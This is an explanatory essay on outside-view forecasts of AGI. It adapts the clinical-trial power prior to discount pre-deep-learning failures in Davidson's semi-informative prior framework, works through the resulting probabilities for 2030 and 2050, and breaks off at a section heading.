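# Power priors and the discounting of old evidence in forecasts of AGI

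## The forecasting problem and seventy years without AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers have been trying to build one since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people consider the start of the field. AGI is probably hard to build, since seventy years of effort have not produced it, and a forecaster should give those failures some weight. But for most of that time researchers had different methods and a tiny fraction of today's computing power, so it is not obvious how much a failure in 1965 should affect a forecast for 2030. Biostatisticians have a similar problem when they combine the results of an old clinical trial with those of a new one. One of their tools, the power prior, lets them count each old observation as a fraction of a new one.

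The problem is easiest to see with a forecaster who knows only that AI research began in 1956 and has not produced AGI. What probability should she give to AGI by 2030, or by 2050? Tom Davidson (2021) asked nearly the same question in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year received only the news that AGI had not arrived and figures on the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computing power.

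This method takes the outside view, a term Davidson borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The forecaster reasons from the record of comparable cases, without a model of how anyone will build AGI. On the inside view, she would work out the remaining steps and estimate how long each will take, and she might well be wrong about what the steps are. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the full report, Davidson recommends the outside view as a starting point that inside-view evidence can then move up or down. This starting point leaves out how good current systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought that this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI, but five years later it may well make them too low.

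### Is it true that there is no AGI yet?

Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Other definitions are less demanding or use different criteria. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review eight definitions and treat AGI as a family of related concepts. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

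"No AGI yet" is therefore a judgement, and it became disputed in September 2026. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on about this time as when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) noted that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Marcus also complained that Huang had not defined AGI. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he judged that Astra met only one or two of his ten criteria. These come from a test that Marcus devised with Miles Brundage, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) gives the pass mark as eight.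 The same review found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a milder standard, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and still rates a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, as "almost" there. Davidson's definition requires competence at virtually every cognitive task, so 2026 is much easier to record as a failure than as a success. Recording it as a success would mean that AGI had already arrived, leaving nothing to forecast.

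### Laplace's rule of succession

Dividing successes by attempts, the obvious way to turn a record into a probability, gives zero for every future year if there have been no successes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) rightly objects that this method is no help with a technology that nobody has invented yet.

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better method for a different problem, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. For someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past n days, he put that probability at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three sunrises, the probability of a fourth is 80%, whereas the simple fraction would give 100%. Davidson applies the same reasoning to AGI. He calls each unit of effort that might have produced AGI a trial, which in the simplest version is a calendar year.

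Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. Laplace's starting assumption is that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance that F years in a row fail is (1 − p)^F, which falls as p rises. After F failures, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting belief by this chance and rescales the result, so the new belief about p has density (F + 1)(1 − p)^F. The mean of this density, 1/(F + 2), is the probability of success in the next year.

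At the end of 2020, when Davidson made his forecast, 64 years had failed, and the rule gives 1/66 for 2021. If 2021 fails too, the figure for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81.

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 65/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 16/81, or 20%. (In the full report the printed product runs on to 81/82, one year too many. Davidson's summary has it right, and the answer is about a fifth either way.)

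Davidson rejects the 20% because Laplace's rule starts too optimistically, giving the first trial a 1/2 probability of success. A forecaster at Dartmouth who followed the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance (10/11) of arriving within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The early optimism still affects later forecasts, because the observed failures are this forecaster's only reason for doubt. Davidson compares her to someone who guesses, from its age alone, that a month-old building will stand for another month. Anyone who knows about buildings has a better reason to expect it to last.

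A second difficulty is that the answer depends on the length of a trial, which has no natural choice. The 91% falls to 83% if a trial is two years and rises to 99% if it is a month.

### The beta prior and the forecasting formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's method of updating but changes the initial prior, the belief about p before the forecaster counts any failures. He replaces the flat distribution with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). The parameters can be read as imaginary earlier results, with a virtual successes and b virtual failures. Each real failure adds one to b. Laplace's flat prior is the case a = b = 1.

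The first-trial probability is the chance of success that the initial prior gives to the first trial, and it equals a/(a + b), the share of successes among the imaginary results. Davidson describes a prior by this probability, which he writes as 1/N, and by the number of virtual successes, v. After F failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + F/v).

N sets the forecaster's starting probability, and v, the number of virtual successes, sets how much failures lower it. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years pass without AGI, her estimate drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds both extremes unreasonable. Someone who gave each year a 1% chance should not be very surprised by 50 failures, yet with a tenth of a virtual success they would cut her estimate by a factor of six. Ten virtual successes would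 suit a forecaster who already had many very similar cases to go on, and nobody has those for AGI. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

With one virtual success the arithmetic is as simple as Laplace's. The initial prior then holds N − 1 virtual failures, to which the record adds F real ones. The next year fails with probability (N − 1 + F)/(N + F), the product over m years cancels as before, and the chance of success within m more trials is

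m / (N − 1 + F + m).

The denominator is the sum of the virtual failures, the real failures and the years still to come. For N = 2, F = 64 and m = 16, it is 81, and the formula gives Laplace's 20%. For N = 300, it is 379, and the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, the figure Davidson reports for AGI by 2036 with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

Before any trials have failed, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is one half, so a forecaster who chooses 1/300 gives AGI an even chance of taking more than 299 years. The length of a trial doesn't matter if she sets N using a probability for a period of real time. Suppose she thinks that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. This requires N = 181 with yearly trials and N = 2161 with monthly trials, and in both cases the chance for the first ten years is 5.3%.

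### How Davidson chooses the first-trial probability

Davidson cannot get N from the failures, so he looks for it in the history of other technologies and discoveries. He uses four groups of comparable cases, or reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
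| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first row is based on eleven scientific and technological advances with a median completion time of 75 years. Davidson concedes that a list of successes is a biased sample, and he tries to allow for that with the conservative figure of 1/300, which amounts to a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort. The second row is based on only two cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and on an assumption that such upheavals are more likely in years of faster technological progress. The third is a check on overconfidence. If a forecaster gives AGI a high probability merely because a scientific field is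 working on it, she should do the same for every other grand project, and she ends up predicting more breakthroughs per decade than she can believe in. The conjectures have the best data of the four but are the least relevant to building a machine.

From these Davidson takes a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his single best guess. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says that a reader could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction. Over that range the probability of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, runs from 1.5% to 8.9%. (Epoch AI gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is the resulting forecast for 2036, and the input behind it is 1/300.)

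The calendar-year calculation is only the first stage of the report. Davidson's full framework has four inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the regime start-time, and the definition of a trial. The regime start-time, which he usually sets at 1956, is the date before which he counts no failures. He also tries defining trials by researcher-years and computing power instead of calendar years. He then mixes forecasts from different choices of input, shifting weight away from those that assigned a high probability to AGI arriving by now. He also gives some weight, initially 10% in his central case, to the possibility that AGI will never come. The mixture gives a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

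In Davidson's framework, the record of failure up to 2020 tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 15%, but it does not justify a figure under 5%. Anyone who goes lower is relying on a belief that AGI was very hard to begin with, or on evidence that the framework omits. This is because the failures lower the probability much less when it starts out small. Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the same failures cut it only to 1/1064, because a forecaster who starts there already expected decades of failure.

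### A failure in 1965 and a failure in 2025

The formula includes no information about the failures except their number. A failed year adds one to F whether it was 1965 or 2025. Under the assumption that p is the same every year, each failure multiplies the likelihood by the same factor, 1 − p, so the order of the failures makes no difference. How close a year came to AGI does not matter either. The disputed near miss of 2026 counts as one failure, just like a year in which no program could hold a conversation.

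Davidson lists the assumption of a constant chance of success among the weaknesses of his framework. In its defence, he compares it with models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, which makes early success very unlikely. After a few decades, the two approaches agreed to within a factor of two on the chance that the next trial would succeed. This is reassuring for setting a rough prior but less so for deciding how much weight the old failures deserve, since discounting them could easily change the estimate by less than a factor of two.

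Davidson's existing inputs can change the weight of a failure only crudely. A later regime start-time removes every failure before the chosen date and leaves every later failure at full strength. More virtual successes reduce the weight of each failure, so that with v = 2 each one counts half as much towards the estimate for the next trial, but this reduces the weight of 2025 as much as that of 1965. When Davidson considers start-times in antiquity, he does allow fractional weights, scaling each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. His basic calculation still counts each calendar year since 1956 as one full trial. A power prior can give old failures a weight between zero and one while recent failures keep their full weight, but no published forecast of AGI appears to use one by name.

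To use it a forecaster has to say which failures are old. A natural dividing line is 2012, when a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers began to move to deep learning in large numbers. Davidson counts 1957 as the first trial, since the field began in the course of 1956. That gives an old era of 55 failed years, from 1957 to 2011, and a deep learning era of 15, from 2012 to 2026. The line is a choice, and someone who thinks that the decisive change came with large language models would draw it several years later. (Philosophers of science have a "problem of old evidence" too, but theirs is the different question of how a fact that scientists already knew can support a theory they think of afterwards.)

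A forecast made at the end of 2026 therefore has F = 70, with 4 trials left to the end of 2030 and 24 to the end of 2050. Davidson's tables start from 2020, so the figures here are new calculations with his formula. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and every failure at full weight, the chance of AGI is 4/373, or 1.1%, by 2030 and 24/393, or 6.1%, by 2050. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chances are 2.3% and 12.4%. All of these are far below current opinion. Sarma and colleagues report a median of about 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2026, although for a less demanding version of AGI than many definitions require. Much of the gap must come from evidence about present systems, which the outside view excludes by design.

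The effect of counting the 55 old failures depends on the probability the forecaster gave to success in the first trial. Under Laplace's rule, which sets that probability at 1/2, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72 if she counts all 70 failures and 1/17 if she counts only the 15 recent ones, a fourfold difference. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, leaving out the old failures raises the chance only from 1/370 to 1/315.

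## How a power prior discounts old data

The power prior comes from medical statistics, where trials often have too few control patients. To find out whether a drug works, doctors compare patients who receive it with a control group who receive a placebo or the usual treatment. For a rare disease, they may find only a few dozen patients in all. They can add data from the control groups of earlier trials, known as historical controls, which are sometimes large. *Sample size reassessment in Bayesian hybrid clinical trials* (2025) dates this practice to the 1940s and warns that the results are valid only if the old and new controls are comparable. They may differ because the earlier patients were sicker, for example, or because the usual treatment has since improved.

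Control data from earlier experiments can change the conclusion of a new one. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) gives a hypothetical example in which 4 of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a certain tumour, and none of 50 unexposed animals do. This difference alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). But if a long series of earlier experiments had found that the tumour is extremely rare in that strain, four cases would be hard to attribute to chance.

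Ibrahim and Chen's formula lets a researcher ignore old data, pool them with new data as if both came from the same trial, or choose anything in between. Neither extreme is satisfactory in the usual situation, which *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes as a small current sample, plenty of old data, and an underlying rate that may have changed since the old data were collected.

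### The formula

The power prior is

π(θ | D0, a0) ∝ L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ).

Here θ is the unknown quantity, such as the share of untreated patients who recover, and D0 is the old data. L(θ | D0) is the likelihood of the old data, or how probable those data are for each possible value of θ. π0(θ) is the initial prior, the belief about θ before anyone looks at either set of data. The ∝ means "proportional to", so the researcher rescales the product to make the probabilities add up to one. She then updates on the new data at full weight.

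The discount parameter, a0, is a number between 0 and 1. At a0 = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and the old data count in full. At a0 = 0 the discounted likelihood is 1 for every value of θ, so only the initial prior is left. In between, each old observation counts as a fraction a0 of a new one, because the likelihood of independent observations is a product with one factor for each, and raising the product to a power raises every factor to that power. A hundred old patients at a0 = 0.3 therefore carry as much information as thirty new ones. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, calls the product of a0 and the number of old observations the borrowed effective sample size.

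The algebra allows an exponent above 1. *The Power Prior*, a 2015 review by Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, rules it out because giving past patients more weight than current ones would be unnatural in a clinical trial.

### A worked clinical example

In an invented example, 20 of 100 old control patients (20%) responded to the usual treatment, as did 12 of 40 new ones (30%). With a uniform initial prior, which is equivalent to adding one response and one non-response to the data, the estimated response rate for the new controls depends on a0 as follows.

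| Discount parameter a0 | Old controls count as | Estimated response rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 31.0% | 7.0 points |
| 0.3 | 6 responses in 30 | 26.4% | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 20 responses in 100 | 23.2% | 3.5 points |

For the middle row, the likelihood of the old data is p^20 × (1 − p)^80, where p is the response rate. Raising it to the power 0.3 gives p^6 × (1 − p)^24, the likelihood of 6 responses in 30 patients. Adding the virtual results and the new patients gives 1 + 6 + 12 = 19 responses in 2 + 30 + 40 = 72, or 26.4%.

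The best row depends on why the two groups differ. If the gap is only chance, the last row is best, because pooling halves the uncertainty without adding bias. But if the response rate really has risen to 30%, pooling gives an answer almost seven points too low and a misleadingly small standard deviation. A low a0 reduces this error, but the doctor then loses most of the precision she hoped to gain from the old patients.

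Ibrahim and Chen found the same sensitivity in a real case. They analysed a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine with 183 patients, using 823 patients from an earlier trial as old data, and let a0 be uncertain instead of fixing it. When a0 averaged 0.02, the 95% interval for the drug's effect included zero. When it averaged 0.53, the interval barely excluded zero. Both analyses used the same patients, so whether the drug appeared to work depended on the weight given to the earlier trial. Ibrahim and Chen advise against relying on one choice, and the 2015 review recommends always including a0 = 0 and a0 = 1 among the values tried.

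### Why use a power?

A researcher could compromise between ignoring old data and pooling them in other ways, such as running both analyses and averaging the two resulting distributions. *On Optimality Properties of the Power Prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha, 2003) gives a reason to prefer the power prior.

A power prior gives a compromise between ignoring the old data and pooling them with the new data. Each of these two approaches produces a distribution for the unknown rate. Updating the power prior on the new data produces the distribution with the smallest weighted total Kullback–Leibler divergence from those two, where the divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The pooled distribution gets weight a0, the same a0 used in the power prior, and the distribution that ignores the old data gets weight 1 − a0.

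Minimising a total of this kind gives the weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, in which each is raised to the power of its weight before they are multiplied together. Both distributions contain the same initial prior and the same new data, so these are unchanged. Only one contains the old likelihood, which therefore ends up raised to the power a0.

This is an argument for the form of the discount and has no bearing on its size, because the third person chose a0 before she began. Reznik makes this point and then derives a best value under one particular objective, which is to predict the new data as well as possible on average. For a single unknown rate his answer is

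a0 = 1 / (1 + 2 × n0 × D),

where n0 is the number of old observations and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, per observation, between the process behind the old data and the one behind the new. If the two processes are identical, D is zero and the formula gives full pooling. If the true response rates in the clinical example were 20% and 30%, D would be about 0.026 and the best a0 about 0.16, so the hundred old patients should count as sixteen.

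With ten thousand old patients and the same two rates, the best a0 would fall to about 0.002, and the old patients would still count as only nineteen. A large old trial measures the old rate very accurately, but it doesn't show how far the rate has moved since. The right a0 therefore depends on the size of the old data set as well as the relevance of each observation, and it is often easier to think about the effective number of observations.

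To use the formula, though, the doctor would need to know the true difference between the old and new rates, and if she knew that, she would have little need for the old patients' data. Reznik argues that a rough guess is enough, because a value of a0 that is wrong by a factor of two makes the predictions only slightly worse.

Reznik also compares discounting with the cruder method of keeping some old observations at full weight and discarding the rest. A doctor who kept thirty of her hundred old patients might pick thirty who responded unusually well. If she keeps all hundred at a0 = 0.3, she has a better estimate of the old rate and still gives it the weight of thirty patients. He proves that, for large samples, the best discount on the full data set predicts better than the best choice of subset.

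### Effective failures in the AGI record

For AGI, p is again the yearly chance of success, the old data are the 55 failed years up to 2011, and the new data are the 15 since. The AGI figures from here on are new calculations. The likelihood of the old era is (1 − p)^55. Raised to the power a0 it becomes

(1 − p)^(55 × a0),

which is the likelihood of an era with 55 × a0 failed years. The discount therefore only shortens the old era. At a0 = 0.5 the 55 old failures become 27.5 effective failures, and with the 15 recent ones the total is 42.5. This is halfway between the 15 failures of a forecaster who ignores the old era and the 70 of one who counts it in full, as the geometric mean requires.

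The forecasting formula, m / (N − 1 + F + m), still works with effective failures as F, because the parameters of a beta distribution do not have to be whole numbers. Under Laplace's rule, where N is 2, the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 is

24 / (1 + 42.5 + 24) = 24 / 67.5, or 36%.

With the old era at full weight the same rule gives 24/95, or 25%.

Davidson's regime start-time could have produced the same 36%. A forecaster who ignored everything before the middle of 1984 and counted every later year in full would also have 42.5 failures, and her forecast would match the discounted one in every year. In the clinical example, it mattered which old patients the doctor kept, because only some had responded. All 55 old years of AI research had the same outcome, so counting half of them in full is the same as counting all of them at half weight, and discounting loses the advantage that Reznik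 proved.

A forecaster who chooses a start-time of 1984 has to argue that something happened around then to make earlier failures irrelevant and later ones fully relevant. With an a0 of 0.5, she only has to argue that a failed year before deep learning is about half as informative as one since. This claim seems easier to believe and to argue about, although she still has to defend the number itself.

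### The limit of what discounting can do

In the clinical example, the old controls lowered the estimate because they had responded less often than the new ones, and they would have raised it if they had responded more often. Old AGI failures can only lower the forecast or, at a0 = 0, leave it unchanged, because the old-era likelihood is never larger for a high p than for a low one, whatever the value of a0. A power prior can reduce or remove this effect, but it cannot raise the forecast above what the initial prior and the 15 recent failures give by themselves.

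That limit depends almost entirely on the initial prior, as it did in the forecasts for 2027. Dropping the old era altogether raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 25% to 24/40, or 60%, under Laplace's rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it raises the chance only from 6.1% to 7.1%, because the discount does not apply to that prior's 299 virtual failures. A forecaster who starts from 1/300 and thinks that AGI is likely by 2050 must therefore have a reason other than discounting old failures. She might reject the 1/300 or be impressed by what current systems can do.

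The 60% is also somewhat suspect. Before the new data come in, a power prior is a forecast that someone could have made at the end of 2011. With Laplace's rule and a0 = 0, that person would have given AGI an even chance of arriving in 2012. Davidson objected to the same absurd optimism in the rule's forecast for the first year after Dartmouth, which was 55 years earlier. At a0 = 0.5 the implied chance for 2012 is 1/29.5, or 3.4%, which is high but not ridiculous. A forecaster who discounts the old era heavily should therefore also reconsider her initial prior, because the old failures may have been the only thing that kept it reasonable.

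### A separate discount for each period

Using one a0 for the whole old era discounts data from 1957 and 2011 equally. Ibrahim and Chen had already allowed for several old data sets, each with its own discount, and Shen, Psioda and Ibrahim (2024) include the option in *BayesPPDSurv*, a software package for planning clinical trials. The researcher raises the likelihood of each old data set to its own power and multiplies the results together. Ye and colleagues suggest this for data collected over a long time, which the researcher can divide into fairly uniform periods.

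For AGI, a forecaster might divide the old era at 1986, when researchers popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks. If she weights the 30 failures up to 1986 at 0.2, they count as 6, and if she weights the 25 from 1987 to 2011 at 0.6, they count as 15. Adding the 15 recent failures makes 36 effective failures in total, and Laplace's rule then gives a 39% chance of AGI by 2050.

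A single a0 of 0.38 for the whole old era would give the same answer, again because every outcome was a failure. Separate discounts matter more in medicine, where one old trial may have found a response rate of 10% and another 30%, so the result depends on which trial the doctor trusts. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of such methods, describes versions that estimate a weight for each source from how well it agrees with the new data. In the AGI case, separate weights mainly let a forecaster reach the total in smaller steps that are easier to defend. It is probably easier to judge how relevant the expert systems of the 1980s are to present research than to judge half a century at once.

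### Weights that fade with age

This approach can also give each year its own weight, which declines steadily with age. McCarthy and Jensen (2014), in *Power Weighted Densities for Time Series Data*, extended the power prior in this way to predict stock returns. The latest observation has a weight of 1, the one before it α, the one before that α², and so on, where α is between 0 and 1. They present it as an alternative to the common practice in finance of using only a fixed window of recent data. Different analysts had chosen windows of 5 and 30 years for similar problems.

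With a yearly factor of 0.95, the 70 failures count as

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^69 = 19.4.

A failure in 1965 counts for 0.04 of a failure in 2026. A failure in 2011 counts for 0.46 and one in 2012 for 0.49, so the forecaster no longer has to defend 2012 as a boundary. With these weights, Laplace's rule gives a 54% chance (24/44.4) of AGI by 2050.

The forecaster has to choose the rate of decay instead, and the forecast is just as sensitive to that choice. At a rate of 0.99 a year, the 70 failures count as 51 and the chance of AGI by 2050 is 32%. At 0.90, they count as 10 and the chance is 69%. McCarthy and Jensen could estimate their rate from the data, by finding the value that best predicted each month's return from the months before it. They had 1,062 months of returns for each of 30 groups of stocks. They also measured how much accuracy is lost by discounting old data when nothing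 has changed. In simulated data with a constant average, their method's typical error was 0.054, compared with 0.045 for a method that weighted all the data equally.

The 69% is above the 60% limit because a steady decay discounts recent failures as well as old ones. At 0.95, the 15 failures of the deep learning era count as 10.7, and at 0.90 they count as 7.9. A single boundary is better for a forecaster who believes that AI research changed completely around 2012 and has been much the same since. Steady decay suits a forecaster who thinks the field is changing all the time, so that even 2016 is a poor guide to 2027.

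That forecaster should expect the change to continue, which makes a large difference to a long forecast. The 54% assumes that the discounting stops at the end of 2026 and that every later failure counts in full. If she goes on discounting at 0.95 a year, the effective number of failures never exceeds 20, and her estimate for the next year stays at about 4.6%. This gives a 68% chance of AGI over 24 years.

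Discounting by powers is older than the power prior. J. Q. Smith proposed a version called the power steady model in 1979. *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2008) describes it as a rule for moving from one period to the next. At the end of each year, the forecaster raises her current distribution for the rate to a power slightly below 1 and uses the result as her prior for the following year. This flattens the distribution a little, to allow for the chance that the rate has changed. McCarthy and Jensen point out that Smith's rule discounts the initial prior along with the data, whereas theirs discounts only the data.

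Discounting the prior along with the data hardly matters under Laplace's rule, because a flat distribution raised to any power is still flat. It matters a great deal for a forecaster who starts in 1957 with a first-trial probability of 1/300. If she discounts only the observed failures, by a factor of 0.95 a year, her chance of AGI in 2027 is 0.3%. If she uses Smith's rule, she also discounts the 299 virtual failures in her prior, which leaves only about nine of them and raises the chance for 2027 to 3.5%. Davidson derived the 1/300 from the general history of ambitious technologies, and there is no obvious reason why that history should become less relevant with every year of AI research. Discounting the 1/300 would make sense if it were an opinion from 1956 that had gone out of date.

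## How much the discount changes the probability of AGI by 2030 and 2050

Ignoring the failures from before the deep learning era can more than double the probability of AGI by 2050 or hardly change it, depending on the first-trial probability. The table below uses one virtual success, counts the 15 failures of the deep learning era in full, and counts the 55 earlier failures as 55 × a0.

| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of | a0 = 1 (70 effective failures) | a0 = 0.5 (42.5) | a0 = 0.1 (20.5) | a0 = 0 (15) |
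|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2030 | 5.3% | 8.4% | 15.7% | 20% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2050 | 25% | 36% | 53% | 60% |
| 1/100 | 2030 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| 1/100 | 2050 | 12.4% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 17.4% |
| 1/300 | 2030 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 1/300 | 2050 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Under Laplace's rule, small differences between heavy discounts matter a lot. Lowering the old era's weight, a0, from 1 to 0.5 removes 27.5 failures and adds about 3 points to the chance of AGI by 2030. Lowering it from 0.1 to zero removes only 5.5 failures but adds about 4 points. A forecaster who thinks the old failures are nearly irrelevant therefore has to specify how much weight to give them.

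A forecaster who uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 doesn't need to decide how much to discount old evidence. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 doubles her probability of AGI by 2050, a far larger change than any discount can produce.

### Why the discount matters so little at 1/100 and 1/300

The forecasting formula is m / (N − 1 + F + m), and a0 affects only F, the number of effective failures. Dropping the old era takes 55 off the denominator and so multiplies the forecast by

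1 + 55 / (N + 14 + m).

The 55 is the number of old failures. The rest of the denominator, N + 14 + m, counts the virtual failures, the 15 recent failures and the years still to come. For a forecast to 2030, this sum is 20 under Laplace's rule, so dropping the old failures multiplies the forecast by 3.75. At 1/300 the sum is 318 and the multiplier is 1.17. Old failures matter when there are many of them relative to the virtual failures, which number one under Laplace's rule and 299 at 1/300.

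A longer horizon weakens the effect of the discount a little, because m is also in the denominator. Ignoring the old era doubles the forecast for 2030 only if the first-trial probability is at least 1/37, and doubles the forecast for 2050 only if it is at least 1/17. Davidson thinks anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify. At 1/50, ignoring the old era multiplies the 2030 forecast by 1.8 and the 2050 forecast by 1.6.

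The number of virtual successes matters as well. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. It gives the first trial the same 1/2 chance as Laplace's rule but puts more of the belief on values of p near 0 and near 1. The product of yearly failure chances no longer cancels neatly, but the chance that the next m years all fail is very close to

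√((F + ¼) / (F + m + ¼)).

Halving Laplace's virtual successes gives a 14% chance of AGI by 2050 at a0 = 1, 20% at 0.5, 32% at 0.1 and 38% at 0. All four are well below Laplace's figures because each failure now counts double. This also makes the discount matter slightly more in proportion, with a 2.8-fold range compared with 2.4-fold for Laplace. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, half a virtual success gives a range of only 5.1% to 6.6%.

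### When the forecaster is unsure where to start

Each row of the table uses a single first-trial probability. A forecaster who is unsure which one to choose can spread her belief over several. The discount then matters more, because old failures both lower the yearly chance within each prior and shift weight from the optimistic priors to the pessimistic ones.

Davidson forecast AGI by 2036 using a mixture with equal initial weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. It gave 9.5% with fixed weights and 5.4% when he updated them on the failures. At the end of 2026, the same mixture gives a 7.3% chance of AGI by 2050 if the old era counts in full, 9.7% at a0 = 0.5 and 16% at a0 = 0. Ignoring the old era more than doubles this forecast, but raises it by only two fifths for someone certain of 1/100.

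The difference comes from the most optimistic prior, 1/10. Its weight falls from a third to 7% after 70 failures but only to 17% after 15, and on that prior alone AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050.

Allowing for the possibility that AGI will never come has a similar effect, which is much stronger under Laplace's rule. Suppose the forecaster gives "never" a 10% probability, Davidson's central figure, and uses Laplace's rule for the rest. If she counts all 70 failures in full, the probability of "never" rises to 89%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 2.8%. If she ignores the old era, the probability of "never" rises only to 64%, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is 22%, nearly eight times as high.

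With the same allowance and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the range is 10.5% to 15.4%. So when the old era counts in full, the forecaster who started out more optimistic ends up with the lower forecast. She expected AGI almost at once, so seventy years of failure nearly convince her that it will never arrive. Davidson found the same odd result when he started with 20% on "never". A first-trial probability of 1/10 then gave 5.9% by 2036, less than the 7.9% from 1/50. He treats this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

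### Davidson's start-times

Davidson excludes every failure before a chosen date, the regime start-time, which is equivalent to giving those failures a weight of a0 = 0. His figures are probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

| Failures counted from | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
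| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

He gives a reason for each start date. Computing power comparable with the brain's first became affordable around 2000, the first digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650. He includes 5000 BC because people have always tried to automate their work. Starting in 2000 removes 44 of the 64 failures he otherwise counts, but at 1/1000 the forecast is the same to two significant figures.

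In the last row, the forecast is about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson calls this misleading, because technology advanced much more slowly in antiquity and a year then should count for less than a year now. His fractional weights reduce the seven thousand years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials, depending on how he scales them. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecast is then between 4.0% and 5.0%. Each of those years counts on average for 2% or 3% of a modern one, so the calculation is effectively a power prior, though it isn't called one.

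When Davidson counts from 5000 BC in this way, even Laplace's rule gives a 5.3% to 7.3% probability of AGI by 2036. He uses this result to argue that a long record of failure does not justify a very low probability. In his framework, counting failures from antiquity can bring the 2036 forecast below 5% but not below 1%.

Recent failures to develop AGI have had a larger effect on Davidson's central estimate. Some readers in 2021 thought that the systems of the day ruled out AGI for another five years. For them, Davidson recalculated the estimate assuming no AGI by the end of 2025, a date that has now passed, and the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

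With calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the corresponding fall is from 16/379 (4.2%) to 11/379 (2.9%). The denominator stays the same because each failed year moves from the count of future years to the count of failures. His central estimate falls further, presumably because it also counts trials by research effort and computing power, which he expected to grow quickly between 2020 and 2025. Discounting the old era cannot reverse any of this, since the five failures are all recent.

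### Moving the boundary from 2012

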